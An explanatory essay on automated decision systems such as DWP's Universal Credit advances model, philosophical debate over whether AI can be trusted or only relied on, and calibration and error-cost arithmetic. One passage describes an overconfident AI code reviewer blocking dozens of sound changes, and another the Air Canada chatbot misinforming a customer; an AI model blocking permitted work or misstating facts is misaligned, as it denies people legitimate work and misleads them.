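# Can AI systems be trusted? Human input, training data and trustworthiness in automated decisions

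## How automated decision systems work and where people shape them

An automated decision system is software that makes, or strongly shapes, a decision about a person, usually by turning data about that person into a score, ranking, label or recommendation. Lenders use such systems to decide who gets a loan, employers to sort applications, hospitals to pick out suspicious scans, welfare offices to choose which claims to check, police forces to decide where to patrol, and courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. Some systems follow rules that officials wrote by hand. Most of the systems people now argue about use machine learning, in which a computer works out the rules from records of past cases.

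People often call an entire automated decision system "the algorithm", which can cause confusion. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) uses the word only for a set of rules for a specific task, and distinguishes those rules from the whole computational system in its social setting, such as facial recognition used by a police force. A decision to stop someone's benefit payment, for example, depends not only on the rules but also on a database, an application form, an office's policy and usually an official who acts on the result, and people have made choices about all of these.

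New cases arose in benefits, hiring and credit in November 2026. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026); the department says staff will make all the decisions. In California, the software company Workday asked a federal judge to stop job applicants from suing it as a group over its screening tools. More than 15,000 people had by then joined the age discrimination part of the case, Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reported. The court had already refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company, a ruling that Sellers (2026) presented in June as a warning to personnel managers in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools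 on notice*. The US Federal Reserve warned that the rent and employment records lenders use in loan decisions can lead to unfair lending by acting as proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for others, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

### From a problem to a decision

Since 2021, DWP has run another such system, a model that estimates how likely each request for a Universal Credit advance is to be fraudulent. An advance is a repayable sum that covers new claimants' bills until their first regular payment. After the department opened applications for advances online, the government's auditors found the service vulnerable to fraud. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, puts the number of suspected fraudulent claims in the first year and a half at 100,000, worth between £98m and £147m. The department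 had been making every applicant attend a face-to-face appointment, but replaced this requirement with a set of other controls, including the model.

That purpose was already a choice, and deciding what problem the software is for is the first choice in building any system. The same claim records could have been used to find the applicants who needed money soonest. Even people with training find it hard to turn a real problem into something a computer can predict. In a 2023 article that opens Black and Stoyanovich's course reader, *Responsibility in the Data Science Lifecycle*, Emily Black and five colleagues describe an exercise with 37 students on a graduate course who had all taken at least one machine learning class. The team that chose public safety defined its prediction task as allocating police to high-risk areas. But allocating police is something a police chief does, and a model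 has nothing to predict until somebody decides what makes an area high-risk. Measuring risk by arrests, emergency calls or convictions would produce different maps.

Next, the developers collect records. They choose whose records to use and which facts about each person, called features, to give the model. In an example from the same article, the American lender Upstart gave its model facts about applicants' education, such as the name of their college. DWP's transparency record from December 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, discloses little more than that the model's features are characteristics of the claim. The department withholds how much data it used, how it cleaned the data and how complete they are, apparently because it thinks the details would help fraudsters.

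At this stage, developers choose the columns of the table. Claimants completing forms, clerks entering data, police officers writing up arrests and others filled in those columns, often years earlier. Earlier decisions also determine who is in the table. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the example of a medical condition for which only patients whom somebody considered ill enough to screen have records.

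Then each past case needs a label, the answer that the system will learn to predict. Developers seldom have the answer they want, so they use a proxy. Suresh and Guttag mention "arrested" as a stand-in for having committed a crime, and a prescription for pain medication as one for a patient's pain. An arrest reflects the police officer's actions as well as the suspect's.

The DWP model has the same feature, though it is easier to miss. The department draws the labels from the outcomes of past advance requests. In its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), it counts a flag as correct if a member of staff went on to refuse payment. The department is therefore measuring the model against officials' decisions, and a flag on an honest applicant counts as correct if an official wrongly refuses payment.

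The next step is training, in which the computer searches for rules that reproduce the labels in the labelled records, now called the training data. In logistic regression, one of the oldest and simplest methods, every feature has a weight. The program multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results to get a total *s*, and converts *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), so that a total of 0 gives 50% and a total of −3 gives about 5%. The computer starts with arbitrary weights, then repeatedly compares the probabilities with the labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

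People decide what kind of model to train and what counts as error. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, trained several kinds of model on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, with a default rate of 15.2% over twelve months. When given one random defaulter and one random borrower who paid, logistic regression gave the defaulter the higher risk score 73.4% of the time. A neural network, which passes the features through several layers of weights, did so 79.2% of the time. The neural network is also much harder for the lender's staff to explain, so the lender has to decide whether the better ranking justifies using it. Developers normally hold some records back during training and test the finished model on them. This test measures how well the model handles new cases similar to those it was trained on, but the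 people it is later used to assess may differ.

The model outputs a probability, and to turn it into a decision, somebody has to set a threshold, the score above which the system flags a case. With a lower threshold, the DWP model would catch more fraud but also send more honest people's requests for checking. The right threshold depends on how many files staff can check and on how bad each kind of mistake is, which no amount of training data can determine.

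Finally, an organisation puts the system to use. At DWP, a flagged request goes to an employee who reviews the evidence and approves or declines it. The employee does not see the risk rating or know that the model made the referral, and the department mixes in requests from a control group so that officials have less reason to presume guilt. A rejected applicant can appeal or ask again. In American criminal courts, by contrast, a judge may see the risk score and interpret it in ways the developers did not expect. Workday, in the filings that Bot Mutiny covered, argues that it only sold the software and made no hiring decisions, and that each customer switches on and configures the tools. Whether or not that succeeds as a legal defence, it fairly describes how much the buyer can shape. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, and the same product can work differently in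 each.

Staff decisions may also become part of the training data. DWP retrains its model when performance drops or when a fairness check finds disparities between groups. If it adds recent outcomes to the older data, the retrained model learns from labels that include recent refusals by staff.

### Language models

Some newer systems replace the scoring model with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People shape a language model through more steps, but they make most of the same choices.

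Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model processes a huge amount of text, much of it from web pages, books and computer code, and learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the ones before it. Nobody needs to label the text by hand, because the right answer is whatever the writer wrote next. But engineers decide which sources to include, which to filter out and how heavily to weight those they keep.

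After pretraining, a language model can continue text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In post-training, developers tune it to answer and behave as they want. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate those answers. Raters then compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, following guidelines that the company wrote. Developers commonly train a second model to predict these ratings, then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Some of the feedback is automated. Other models grade answers against principles that people wrote, and computers can often check the results of mathematics or programming tasks that people chose.

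The organisation that deploys the model then adds its own instructions, which the model receives before the user's message. A welfare office might instruct it to summarise each claimant's file and recommend whether to check the claim. If the office changed "recommend a check if the documents contradict each other" to "recommend a check if anything is unclear", the model would probably flag more claimants, without any retraining. The instruction acts as a threshold, but it contains no number that anyone could look up.

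### An invented claims screen

To see how mistakes are counted, suppose a benefits office uses an automated system to find improper claims, meaning claims it should not pay as they stand. The system processes 10,000 claims, of which 250 are improper. It flags 800 for staff to check, and 200 of those are improper.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper claims | 200 | 50 | 250 |
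| Proper claims | 600 | 9,150 | 9,750 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

Four measures describe this screen. The base rate is the share of all claims that are improper, 250 of 10,000, or 2.5%. In a parliamentary answer in October 2026, a minister put UK benefit fraud at a similar 2.2%, though this is probably a share of spending rather than of claims (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Sensitivity is the share of improper claims that the screen catches, 200 of 250, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are improper, 200 of 800, or 25%. The false positive rate is the share of proper claims that the screen wrongly flags, 600 of 9,750, or about 6%.

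The last two are easy to confuse. Three out of four flagged claims are proper even though the false positive rate is only 6%. Both figures are correct because proper claims outnumber improper ones by 39 to 1, so a small share of the proper claims can outnumber a large share of the improper ones. If a quarter of all claims were improper, a screen with the same sensitivity and false positive rate would have a precision of about 81%. A precision that a vendor quotes from one office is therefore of little use to another unless the two have similar base rates.

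The screen can still be useful with a precision of 25%. If staff picked 800 claims at random, they would find about 20 improper ones, a tenth of what they find with the screen. DWP makes a similar comparison in the fairness assessment of its own model, where it reports that staff confirmed fraud among flagged requests 2.9 times as often as in a random control sample.

A real office never has the whole table, because it only finds out about the claims its staff check. This is why DWP also sends staff a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk. In a letter to MPs, DWP reported that staff had rejected around 7,000 flagged requests over three years. That figure belongs in the top left cell, although it counts officials' refusals rather than proven fraud. Calculating the model's sensitivity would also require an estimate of the fraudulent requests it let through.

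One of the 600 people with a proper claim, whose payment is delayed while an official reviews her file, might ask whether the screening software can be trusted. She could be asking what it would mean to trust software, or the office that runs it, beyond relying on it to work. She could also be asking what would have to be true of the software and the people around it for that trust to be reasonable. The question of meaning has to come first, because what counts as a good reason to trust something depends on what trust is.

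## What trust is, and whether a machine can be trusted

To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will do a certain thing. People rely on other people, machines and nature. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the examples of a ticket seller, a microwave door and the tide. If the claimant whose payment is waiting for review has promised to pay her landlord the rent on Friday, she has relied on the benefits office and its software, whatever she thinks of either.

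Most philosophers agree that trust is reliance plus something more. They usually explain the difference by how people react when things go wrong, an approach that comes from a 1986 article by the philosopher Annette Baier. Someone who merely relied is disappointed, while someone who trusted may feel betrayed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of an alarm clock, which can disappoint its owner by breaking but cannot betray her.

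Two cases in Hatherley (2020), *Limits of trust in medical AI*, show that the same difference exists between people. Stan, a burglar, has noticed that Jane leaves home at nine every Monday and returns at seven, and plans his burglary around her absence. Brendan, who is chronically ill and in more pain than usual, goes to the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years. Both men rely on someone else, but Stan has no complaint against Jane if she stays at home with a cold, whereas Brendan would have one against his doctor if she did not bother to examine him.

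Baier's wording was milder than the contrast between betrayal and disappointment that others took from it. She wrote that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most of the literature ignores the middle phrase. The milder version suits ordinary dealings with an office. A caseworker who forgets a file has hardly betrayed the claimant, but he has let her down and owes her an apology, as a faulty alarm clock would not.

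Trust is an attitude, and trustworthiness is whatever makes it deserved, so either can occur without the other. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the debate, gives the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years with no medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her because they did not know this. A trustworthy person can also go untrusted, as when a listener disbelieves an honest and competent speaker because of her race or sex.

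The same gap can exist with software. *Trust in medical artificial intelligence* (Nickel, 2022) quotes an article advising programmers and technology managers that people will trust an AI system sooner if it looks like a humanoid or a loyal pet. A system's appearance does not change its error rate, so a survey in which most people say they trust a system is weak evidence that they should.

### What trust adds to reliance

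On what philosophers call the rational account, trusting people is little more than weighing the possible gains and losses and judging that they will probably do as expected. The standard counterexample, from Nancy Potter, is a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal action. They can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but few people would call him trustworthy. People can also trust without a confident prediction. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car knowing that he may well abuse their trust, but hoping that the gesture will make him more responsible.

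Russell Hardin requires more of the trustee. In his view, Anna trusts Ben if she believes that he takes her interests into account because they are hers. Hardin applied this view to machines in 2002, writing, "I would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton", even one built to serve his interests, though he might rely on it heavily.

Baier thought that trust differs from mere reliance because it involves relying on the other person's goodwill. Karen Jones added that the trusted person should be moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. Their account easily handles the case of the sexist employer, but it has counterexamples of its own. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. People also trust strangers to behave decently without supposing that the strangers feel anything for them. One could stretch "goodwill" to cover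 conscientiousness and common decency, but Jones herself later worried that the word would then mean just any positive motive.

Katherine Hawley defines trust without reference to motives. In her view, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to keep it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates this with a man who regularly brings too much lunch to work because he misjudges quantities, and a colleague who regularly eats what is left. The colleague may come to rely on the leftovers, but if one day there are none she has no grievance, because he never undertook to feed her.

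Her account also explains distrust, which arises when someone has a commitment and others expect them to break it. In an example from a University of St Andrews page about her work, people do not rely on their friends to buy them champagne five days a week, but it would be odd to say that they distrust their friends to do it, because the friends made no such commitment.

A closely related view is that trust adds a normative expectation, meaning a belief about what the other person ought to do. The parents who lend the car may not predict that their son will drive carefully, but they think he should, and they will blame him if he does not. Such expectations can come from a promise, a professional role or common decency. Each of these accounts has trouble with some cases of trust between people, and none is generally accepted. Any argument that software fails to meet the conditions for trust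 therefore relies on disputed conditions.

### The argument that people can only rely on AI

Hatherley and Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, both argue that nobody can properly trust an AI system. Their reasoning has the same structure:

1. To trust someone, as opposed to merely relying on them, is to expect them to act from a suitable motive, such as goodwill, or to hold them responsible for doing what they should.
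2. That attitude is appropriate only towards something that can have such motives or bear such responsibility.
3. AI systems have no such motives and cannot bear responsibility.
4. So people can rely on AI systems, but trust in them is always misplaced.

The conclusion concerns whether trust is appropriate. Plenty of people do feel trust towards software, and Ryan does not deny it.

Ryan lists five components of trust and checks AI against each. People can have confidence in an AI system and believe it is competent, and they are vulnerable to what it does. But it cannot betray them, and it has no concern for them. A programmer can give it goals and make it imitate an emotional reaction, but in Ryan's view nothing it does matters to it.

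The hardest case Ryan considers comes from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines owning a driverless car with a robot chauffeur. On the way to hospital with his sick wife, Tavani orders the robot to drive through a red light, and it refuses. He says he would feel let down, which in Baier's wording is already more than disappointment. But he concedes that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its program left it no freedom to do anything else. Ryan sees this simply as a case of someone trusting a machine more than he should.

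Hatherley puts more weight on responsibility. If an AI system misses a diagnosis and the patient dies, people hold the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital responsible, and blaming the software would seem misguided. Hatherley compares trusting an AI system with trusting the sun to rise in the east, which everyone confidently expects, though nobody would blame the sun if it didn't.

Others object to the consequences of calling AI trustworthy. They argue that officials and companies who do so treat AI as able to answer for its own conduct, which lets the people who built it avoid responsibility. Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, predicts that malicious developers will blame a system's "autonomy or consciousness" to escape liability. She also thinks that nobody should need to trust AI, because engineers can build it to record what it did and why. She writes that after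 every death a driverless car had caused by then, the world knew within a week what the car had perceived and how it had interpreted it. Ryan similarly argues that manufacturers would gladly blame a car's software for a crash if the public let them.

Nickel doubts both halves of this argument. Accountability can be a reason for trust rather than a replacement for it. A passenger may feel calm getting into a driverless car because she knows its manufacturer will have to answer for a crash. And when nobody accepts the blame for a system, the number of organisations involved is usually a better explanation than confusion about whether software is a person. Workday's defence in the hiring case fits this, since the company points to its customers and not to its software. Whether people who talk of trusting AI blame its makers less is an empirical question that philosophical argument cannot settle.

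### Objections and replies

Most critics deny that trust requires goodwill or responsibility in the thing trusted, and few claim that a scoring model has goodwill. Mainz, replying to Hatherley in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, notes that at least one philosophical account of trust between agents allows for trustworthy medical AI. This is unsurprising, given how little philosophers agree about trust between people.

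Andrea Ferrario and colleagues answered Hatherley in 2020 with a less demanding notion of trust, which they call simple trust. A doctor who starts to use a diagnostic tool compares its suggestions with her own judgement and learns where it tends to go wrong. After enough cases she stops checking, and from then on she trusts it. The tool needs no motives, because trust here describes the doctor's behaviour. Ferrario and Loi (2022) develop the idea under the name "trust as anti-monitoring" in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*. The idea has some basis in ordinary usage, since we would say that a man who reads his wife's messages every night does not trust her.

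Durán and Pozzi reply that reliance does not need monitoring either. People drive over bridges for years without inspecting them, and it is hard to see why this is more than reliance. Simple trust can also be a mistake. In the invented benefits office, staff who have grown used to the screen might stop reading the flagged files closely and refuse the claims. They would then have simple trust in the screen, even though three in four of the claims it flags are proper. To avoid endorsing such cases, Ferrario now requires reliance to be appropriate, which in decision-making depends on how well the person and the system perform together. Trust becomes a measure of how efficient the reliance is, so any reliance involves some trust. Ferrario even suggests that reliance may have to replace trust as the more useful concept for AI, so the remaining difference from Hatherley is mostly one of vocabulary.

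Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, start from trustworthiness instead. They think that accounts based on goodwill are modelled too closely on human beings, because one can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy without asking whether it means well. On their account, something is trustworthy to the degree that it is disposed to meet its obligations, and a machine's obligations come from its function. That function depends partly on what the designer intended and partly on how things of the same kind have benefited people in the past, where that benefit explains why people still make them. For example, a knife's function is to cut, both because its designer intended it to cut and because people keep making knives for their usefulness in cutting.

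A machine's history matters when its design is bad. Suppose a cancer detector is designed in a way that leaves it unable to recognise the most common tumours. Nobody would call it trustworthy, even though it works as its designers intended. Simion and Kelp can explain why. People keep building cancer detectors because they find tumours, and this one does not. If a machine's commitments came from its design alone, as one might try to argue using Hawley's account, this detector would be as trustworthy as one that works. Simion and Kelp can also explain why different systems must meet different requirements to be trustworthy. A credit-scoring system should give reasons, because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their scores, while a patient may gain little from an explanation of a complicated diagnostic system.

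Simion and Kelp's account has two problems. The first is that a heart also has a function, yet a heart that fails wrongs no one. The "obligations" that come from function do not seem to be the kind that people can resent a thing for breaking, so Hatherley could accept everything Simion and Kelp say and still call the result reliability at the right task. The second problem arises only for systems that judge people on someone else's behalf. Suppose benefits offices keep buying a screening system because its delays lead honest claimants to give up, which saves money. By the historical test, discouraging claimants has become part of the system's function, and the more claimants it discourages, the more trustworthy it is. Simion and Kelp could answer that the function of claims screening systems in general is to find improper claims. But then somebody has to decide which of a system's benefits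 count as part of its function, and the people it assesses may not have a say.

Nickel grants that software has no goodwill and cannot take the blame, but thinks a doctor can still trust it in a sense that goes beyond prediction. She gives it discretionary authority, the power to settle a question that the rules leave open. Suppose she used to decide from experience whether a fragile patient should have a certain treatment, and now largely follows a colour-coded risk score. She does so partly because she predicts that the score will be right and partly because it ought to be, given what the software is for. In Nickel's terms, the software is the object of a moral obligation, but the people who built and installed it bear that obligation and owe it to her. She trusts them through the software, much as someone in quarantine may trust couriers she never sees.

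Durán and Pozzi find it unclear who or what is being trusted on this account. If developers and their clients are responsible for everything, perhaps they are all that is trusted, and Nickel deliberately leaves that possibility open. Ryan could accept most of the account, since he already describes eBay's customers as relying on the website and trusting the company. He and Nickel still disagree about the effect of talking about trust in software. Ryan thinks it excuses the makers from responsibility, while Nickel thinks makers who invite such trust take on an obligation. Nickel's view seems stronger, because a company that advertises its tool as fit for a certain decision has given an assurance that its customers can hold it to.

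However, Nickel's account fits the doctor better than the benefit claimant, because the doctor hands over some of her own authority. People who ask DWP for an advance don't, since the department decided for them that a model would choose which requests to hold up. If they trust anyone, they trust the department.

A few philosophers dispute the premise that AI systems have nothing like motives. In *Intentional machines*, Starke and colleagues (2022) attribute a weak form of agency to AI systems. They borrow the sociologist Bruno Latour's example of a Berlin key, which its owner cannot take out of the lock without locking the door. The key helps get residents to lock up, and if that makes it a minimal kind of agent, an AI system can be one too. But residents who find the door open do not blame the key, so this kind of agency does not supply the responsibility that Hatherley and Ryan say is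 missing.

Trust in AI and trust in people can also be treated as two notions with a common core. In both, someone who is vulnerable depends on something reliable and wants an assurance beyond a good record. That assurance comes from goodwill or moral obligation between people, and from features such as fairness, transparency and human oversight in the case of AI. Defenders of this view can agree that software has no motives but deny that this matters, since only trust in people depends on motives. This avoids the argument without refuting it, because Hatherley and Ryan were writing about trust in people. Donati (2025), in *Trust, Trustworthiness and the Moral Dimension in human-AI Interactions*, also looks for a middle position, rejecting both the wholesale dismissal of trust in artificial agents and the description of it as "genuine" trust.

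Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, argues against using the same word for the two notions because trust has a particular function. It helps people cope with being vulnerable, and it can only do this when the trustee responds to it. For example, a clerk who learns that a claimant will lose her home without the payment may move her file to the top of the pile. Al argues that it makes sense to trust animals and institutions, although they are not persons, because they can respond to trust too. A narrow AI system, meaning one built for a specific task, cannot respond in this way. The claims screen will give the claimant the same score however much she depends on it, unless her need is one of its features.

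### Chatbots that make promises

A chatbot can produce a different reply when a user explains how much depends on it. If the office connects it to the case files, it may also take a different action, such as marking her claim as urgent. It can also write, "I'll make sure that your caseworker sees this by Friday", which a scoring model never does. In 2020, Ryan limited the argument to narrow AI and called anything more general speculative, but the language models of 2026 handle too wide a range of tasks to count as narrow. Ferrario mentions the issue briefly and expects some scholars to keep describing trust in AI in human terms, especially because language models are so persuasive.

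On Hawley's account, trust in the chatbot depends on whether its sentence creates a commitment, and if so, whose. Simion and Kelp say that AI systems do not, strictly speaking, commit to doing things. One reason to agree is that a person who breaks a promise can be blamed and may have to make amends. A chatbot with the right access may pass on the claimant's documents more dependably than a busy clerk, but if it fails to, she can get nothing from it except another message. Bryson points out that the law deters people because they suffer when they lose liberty, property or status, and that nobody can build an AI system that such losses would deter in the same way.

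The claimant may still be entitled to expect that what she was told is true. People who assert something take responsibility for its being true or justified, and Nickel thinks users can reasonably hold a machine to the same standard when it presents something as a fact. The responsibility then falls on the organisation that deployed the machine. A Canadian tribunal reached much the same result in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which is almost the excuse Bryson had predicted. The tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay.

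The argument about motives is less secure for chatbots than for scoring models. Jones requires that the trusted person be moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. A language model's output does change when a user says they are counting on it, and Al's test of responsiveness does not obviously exclude the model. Ryan would say that none of this matters to the model. That may well be right, but it depends on whether language models feel anything, which researchers have no agreed way to test. The argument about responsibility holds either way, because even a chatbot with feelings could not at present compensate anyone or lose its job.

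### "Trustworthy AI" in official documents

Governments and standards bodies use "trustworthy" more loosely than philosophers do. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines trustworthiness in its 2022 vocabulary for AI.

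| Document | What makes AI trustworthy |
|---|---|
| EU expert group's guidelines | Oversight by people, who keep their freedom to decide; safety and technical soundness; protection of privacy and careful handling of data; transparency; fair treatment of all groups; benefit to society and the environment; accountability |
| NIST framework | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; fair, with harmful bias managed |
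| ISO vocabulary | Ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way |

None of the three requires a machine to have goodwill. The EU and NIST lists overlap heavily, though only the EU group lists human oversight and effects on society and the environment as separate requirements. ISO's definition is much more general and does not specify whose expectations count. A benefits office may expect a screening system to cut losses, while claimants expect it not to delay their rent money, and a system could verifiably meet the first expectation but fail the second.

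Ryan criticises the EU group in particular. It wanted the technology itself to be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations around it, but acknowledged that people do not normally describe machines that way. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". Simion and Kelp object that a list of properties provides no reason for including one and leaving out another.

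Hatherley and Ryan would both replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI", but "reliable" doesn't cover everything on the lists. A claims screen could catch 80% of improper claims year after year and still wrongly flag disabled people twice as often as everyone else, with no explanation and no appeal. It would be reliable in the ordinary sense but fail the EU group's requirements on fairness, transparency and accountability. Still, officials could drop the word "trustworthy" and ask for every property on the lists by name. Dropping the word might even help. Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues argue in *Before and beyond trust* that making public trust the basis of people's relationship with medical AI is ineffective at best.

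The suggestion that the software itself has made a commitment would disappear. The claimant could still ask how often the screen is wrong, whether it is wrong more often about people like her, and who will correct a mistake. The office can answer with evidence. Whether the people who run the screen care about the answers, and would admit to bad ones, is a question about trust in Baier's sense.

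## When relying on a system is justified

Accuracy alone does not justify relying on a system. Officials who have used the claims screen for a year may act on its flags out of habit, and they might defend this by saying that the screen is usually right. Of the 10,000 claims in the invented office, it correctly flags 200 and correctly leaves 9,150 alone, so it is right in 93.5% of cases. But a rule that flags nobody would be right in 97.5% of cases, because 9,750 of the claims are proper, and it would never find an improper one. Accuracy counts a missed improper claim and a wrongly investigated proper one as equally bad, which they seldom are.

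### What each mistake costs

Suppose an official has a claim in front of her with a probability *p* of being improper. If she investigates and the claim is proper, the mistake costs c_FP (for "false positive"). If she pays and the claim is improper, the mistake costs c_FN (for "false negative"). Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Investigating then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × c_FP, and paying without a check has an expected cost of *p* × c_FN. Investigating is cheaper when

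*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

A flagged claim has a 25% chance of being improper, so acting on a flag is justified only if missing an improper claim is more than three times as bad as a wrongful investigation. The totals have the same ratio: compared with flagging nobody, the screen catches 200 improper claims but leads to 600 wrongful investigations. If the two mistakes are equally bad, a flagged claim would need a more than 50% chance of being improper to justify acting on it, and the office would do better to switch the screen off.

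In practice, correct decisions also cost something, because staff spend time investigating improper claims, and this raises the threshold. Deciding which costs to count is harder. Suppose a wrongful investigation takes £50 of staff time and missing an improper claim loses £400. The threshold is then 50/450, or about 11%, and the flags are well worth following. Counting the £150 that a claimant pays in late fees and borrowing when their rent money is held up raises the threshold to 200/600, or 33%, and the same flags are no longer worth following. An office that leaves out claimants' costs can justify the screen to itself but not to them. Some people would also object that savings to the public cannot make up for harm to an honest claimant, however favourable the sum.

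The 25% is also only an average. Perhaps 400 of the 800 flagged claims have a 45% chance of being improper and the other 400 have a 5% chance. With a threshold of 33%, the office should investigate the first 400 and pay the rest. To do that, it needs an accurate probability for each claim.

### Calibration

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the claims it gives a 20% chance of being improper, about 20% should turn out to be improper. Suppose the office checks 1,000 claims, whatever their scores, and finds the following.

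| Probability the system gave | Claims | Improper | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| 60% | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The system is well calibrated for the first 900 claims but badly overconfident about the last 100. With a threshold of 33%, the office would investigate those 100, although it should not, because their actual rate is 30%. A common summary of calibration averages the gaps between stated and actual rates, weighted by the number of cases. Here the average gap is only 3 percentage points because most claims have no gap, which shows that a good average can hide a fault in the cases on which people act.

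*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software team that lets an AI reviewer block any code change when the reviewer is more than 85% confident of having found a bug. After a month, the team discovers that predictions made with 90% confidence are right only 55% of the time, and that the policy has delayed dozens of sound changes.

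A useful system must not only be well calibrated but also discriminate, in the statistical sense of giving improper claims higher scores than proper ones. In the invented office, where 2.5% of claims are improper, a system that gave every claim a 2.5% chance of being improper would be perfectly calibrated but would not help staff choose which claims to check.

### Computational reliabilism

All these figures describe past cases, but the official has to decide about the next one. Computational reliabilism is a theory of when someone is justified in believing a computer's output. It is based on process reliabilism, a view associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, which says a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain the process. In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Durán and Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations,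 which can involve too many steps for anyone to follow. Durán and Jongsma extended it to medical AI in 2021. The main competing view is that justification comes from transparency, meaning knowledge of how the system reached its output.

In the version set out by Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and a reliable algorithm is one whose outputs are true most of the time. A good record is not quite sufficient. The algorithm must have a propensity to get things right, so that it would also do so in suitable cases it has not yet met. Since nobody can observe a propensity directly, people have to infer it from what Durán calls reliability indicators, which come in three kinds:

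- Technical performance covers how developers collected the data, tested the code and measured the errors.
- Scientific practice covers whether the system draws on theories and methods that specialists in the field accept.
- The social construction of reliability covers scrutiny by other researchers, regulators and the public.

To show why the technical kind is insufficient, Durán uses a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. Given one photograph from each group, the network gave the criminal's photograph the higher "criminal" score about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the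 pictures. Durán argues that they still had no justification for judging anyone a criminal by their face. The network sorted those photographs well, but no accepted theory connects the shape of a mouth with crime.

A better case is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and papers. Researchers used it to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. As Durán and Pozzi recount, other doctors then warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in certain patients, and the researchers agreed to be cautious about recommending it for them. The dispute made the output more credible because critics had looked for its weaknesses and the team had narrowed its recommendation in response.

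Durán developed these indicators for science, and a welfare office may have trouble supplying them. It can measure error rates, but there is no established science of improper claims comparable to medicine. Outsiders also can't examine whether the model's features make sense if the office keeps them secret, as DWP does. On this theory, hiding the features from fraudsters also removes some of the grounds for relying on the model.

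One objection is that a reliable system can still make a grave mistake. Durán and Pozzi imagine a diagnostic system that usually agrees with cancer specialists but tells one patient with cancer that he is healthy. The system is still right most of the time, so it counts as reliable under computational reliabilism, and they ask whether doctors are entitled to go on using it. A reliabilist can reply that any fallible process makes mistakes, including a specialist's judgement. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, a January 2026 restatement of the theory, adds that reliability provides only "defeasible reasons" to act, which further evidence can defeat.

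The missed cancer may be such evidence. Little has changed if testing had led doctors to expect misses like this one. But if the cancer was a rare tumour that the system never recognises, doctors should stop relying on the system for patients who might have that tumour.

In that reply, "most of the time" is too weak a standard. Most people screened for a cancer do not have it, so a system that called everyone healthy would meet the standard. The required accuracy should depend on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a cancer is 99 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary further test, doctors should order the test whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 1%. They can therefore act on a "healthy" result only if such results are right at least 99% of the time.

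Durán and Pozzi also worry about the "tyranny of the few". Nobody is likely to have every relevant indicator for a system, so the few available can influence the verdict too much. They reply that indicators come from independent sources, and that people should gather as many different ones as possible. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* offers another indicator, which is whether people and the system do better together than either does alone. Durán and Pozzi admit that it is unclear how many indicators are enough. Independence may matter more than the number, since an error rate, an expert review and a customer's endorsement that all come from the vendor's sales team are closer to one indicator than to three.

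### Which past cases count

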